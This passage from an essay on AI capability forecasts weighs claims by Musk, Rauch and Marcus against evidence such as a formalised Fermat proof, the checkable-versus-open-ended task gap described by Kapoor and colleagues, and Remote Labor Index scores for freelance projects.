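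His second example was writing novels and articles good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. In July, Rauch had called AI poor at writing, so on this point he was closer to Marcus than to Musk. The example is hard to test because literary judges disagree even about books written by people.

Marcus then wrote that, of the ten challenges he had set for AI at the end of 2024, the number solved still looked to be "approximately zero". One of the ten was to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem about two months later. The challenge covers *arbitrary* proofs, so one success does not complete it, but a system that can handle one of the longest and most difficult proofs in number theory can probably handle many others. "Approximately zero" was already a risky description of that challenge when Marcus wrote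 it in September, and it was out of date by November.

Another of the ten challenges was to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Solving two open problems about black holes is real research, but physicists solve open problems every month and very few win the prize for it. That challenge remains unmet, as do those that depend on literary quality.

Marcus also cited poor productivity figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to show that AI had barely affected the economy. These figures are stronger evidence against Musk's claim at the G20 that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30% than against his forecast of superhuman AI. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so productivity may stay flat for some time after the technology works.

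### From finding flaws to all digital work

Rauch and Musk seem to have reasoned that if AI agents can find serious flaws in a large product like Artifactory, they should soon be able to do the rest of the work people do on computers. In their view, finding such flaws takes expert knowledge, patience and some imagination, and most other computer work requires the same qualities, usually to a lesser degree.

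The problem with this reasoning is that an agent can check a suspected security flaw by trying it on a test server, but much other work allows no such check.

Repeated attempts help an agent much more when it can test the results. Suppose an agent has only a 1% chance of finding a working attack each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 tries, and the test server shows which one works. Now suppose the same agent writes 300 business plans, of which about three are excellent. If nobody, including the agent, can tell which three, a client who picks one still has a 1% chance of getting an excellent plan, the same as if the agent had written only one.

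Checks also help with training. When a computer can mark the answers, developers can give a model millions of practice problems and reward it for each correct solution. This is harder when experts have to read every answer and may disagree.

Chess is the extreme case, since the rules settle who has won. Musk's comparison with Stockfish therefore assumes the conditions most favourable to AI. Software comes fairly close to those conditions, because a computer can run a program and test it, but tests cannot show whether the programmer built what the customer needed. Most of the professions on the list that circulated on X contain both kinds of work:

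| Work | What a computer can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what matters, and whether others can maintain the code |
| Accounting | Whether the books balance | How much of the money owed will never arrive |
| Legal work | Whether a cited case exists | Which argument is most likely to persuade the judge |
| Research | Whether a formal proof is correct | Whether the question was worth asking |
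| Customer support | Whether the refund went through | Whether the customer deserved one |

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They wrote this on 10 November, when they announced a non-profit to study AI's effects on society. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which leading AI agents carried out AI research and wrote it up in papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

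That experiment bears on the argument from recursive self-improvement. To build better AI without people, agents will have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, as well as write and test the code. According to Kapoor and colleagues, most evaluations measure only the parts of this work with easily checked answers, so they could make self-improvement look closer than it is.

The experiment has limits. Its results date from July, before Anthropic released its November model, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. Agents that fail to write an acceptable paper on their own may still save human researchers a lot of time. Kapoor and colleagues are not sceptics of Marcus's kind. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology.

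Work that a computer can't check today can also become checkable. Mathematicians once had to read a proof to know whether it was right, but formalisation now lets a computer do much of that checking. If AI models could reliably assess business plans or legal arguments, agents could use those assessments much as they use a test server. Musk's forecast depends heavily on whether this happens by the end of 2027.

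### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer than most tests to measuring what Musk forecast. It is based on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture, video animation and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of about 29 hours on each project, although half took less than 12.

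An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the two results as a client might. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent can't use a test server during the project to check whether its animation or floor plan is good enough, so the index includes much of the open-ended work that the search for flaws leaves out.

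In October 2025, two months before the deadline in Musk's 2024 forecast, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. An AI that could do so little of what ordinary freelancers do was plainly not smarter than any human. By 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in the same comparison.

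This growth is the best evidence for Musk's forecast, because it took little more than a year and included work that a computer cannot grade. It also counts against reading Kapoor and colleagues as saying that AI cannot do open-ended work. The chasm they describe could still be growing if AI improved even faster on tasks with checkable answers. The freelance projects are also better defined than original research, because a client has already decided what to make.

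If the score kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month as it did over the past year, it would reach roughly 85% by the end of 2027. Scores on such tests often rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again as they approach 100%, and a curve of that shape through the same two scores gives roughly 97%. Two scores are far too few to show which projection is right, or whether progress will continue at all. The remaining projects may also be the hardest.

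The level of 41.3% is much less favourable to Musk. The best agent still did worse than the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten, 13 months before his deadline. A client also cannot know in advance which projects will fail, so someone has to check every result, and in some fields that takes almost as much skill as doing the work.

Even a score of 100% would not mean his forecast had come true. The index counts a tie as a success, so an agent could score 100% by matching the freelancers on every project, and many of them are not among the best in their field. But a second freelancer would probably not match the first on every project either, so an agent could be better than most freelancers and still score well below 100%.

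The index also leaves out some common kinds of digital work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required a freelancer to deal with the client during the work or to belong to a team. Musk's forecast covers tasks such as managing a budget for a year, calming an angry customer and persuading colleagues to drop a bad plan, which people often do entirely through a computer.
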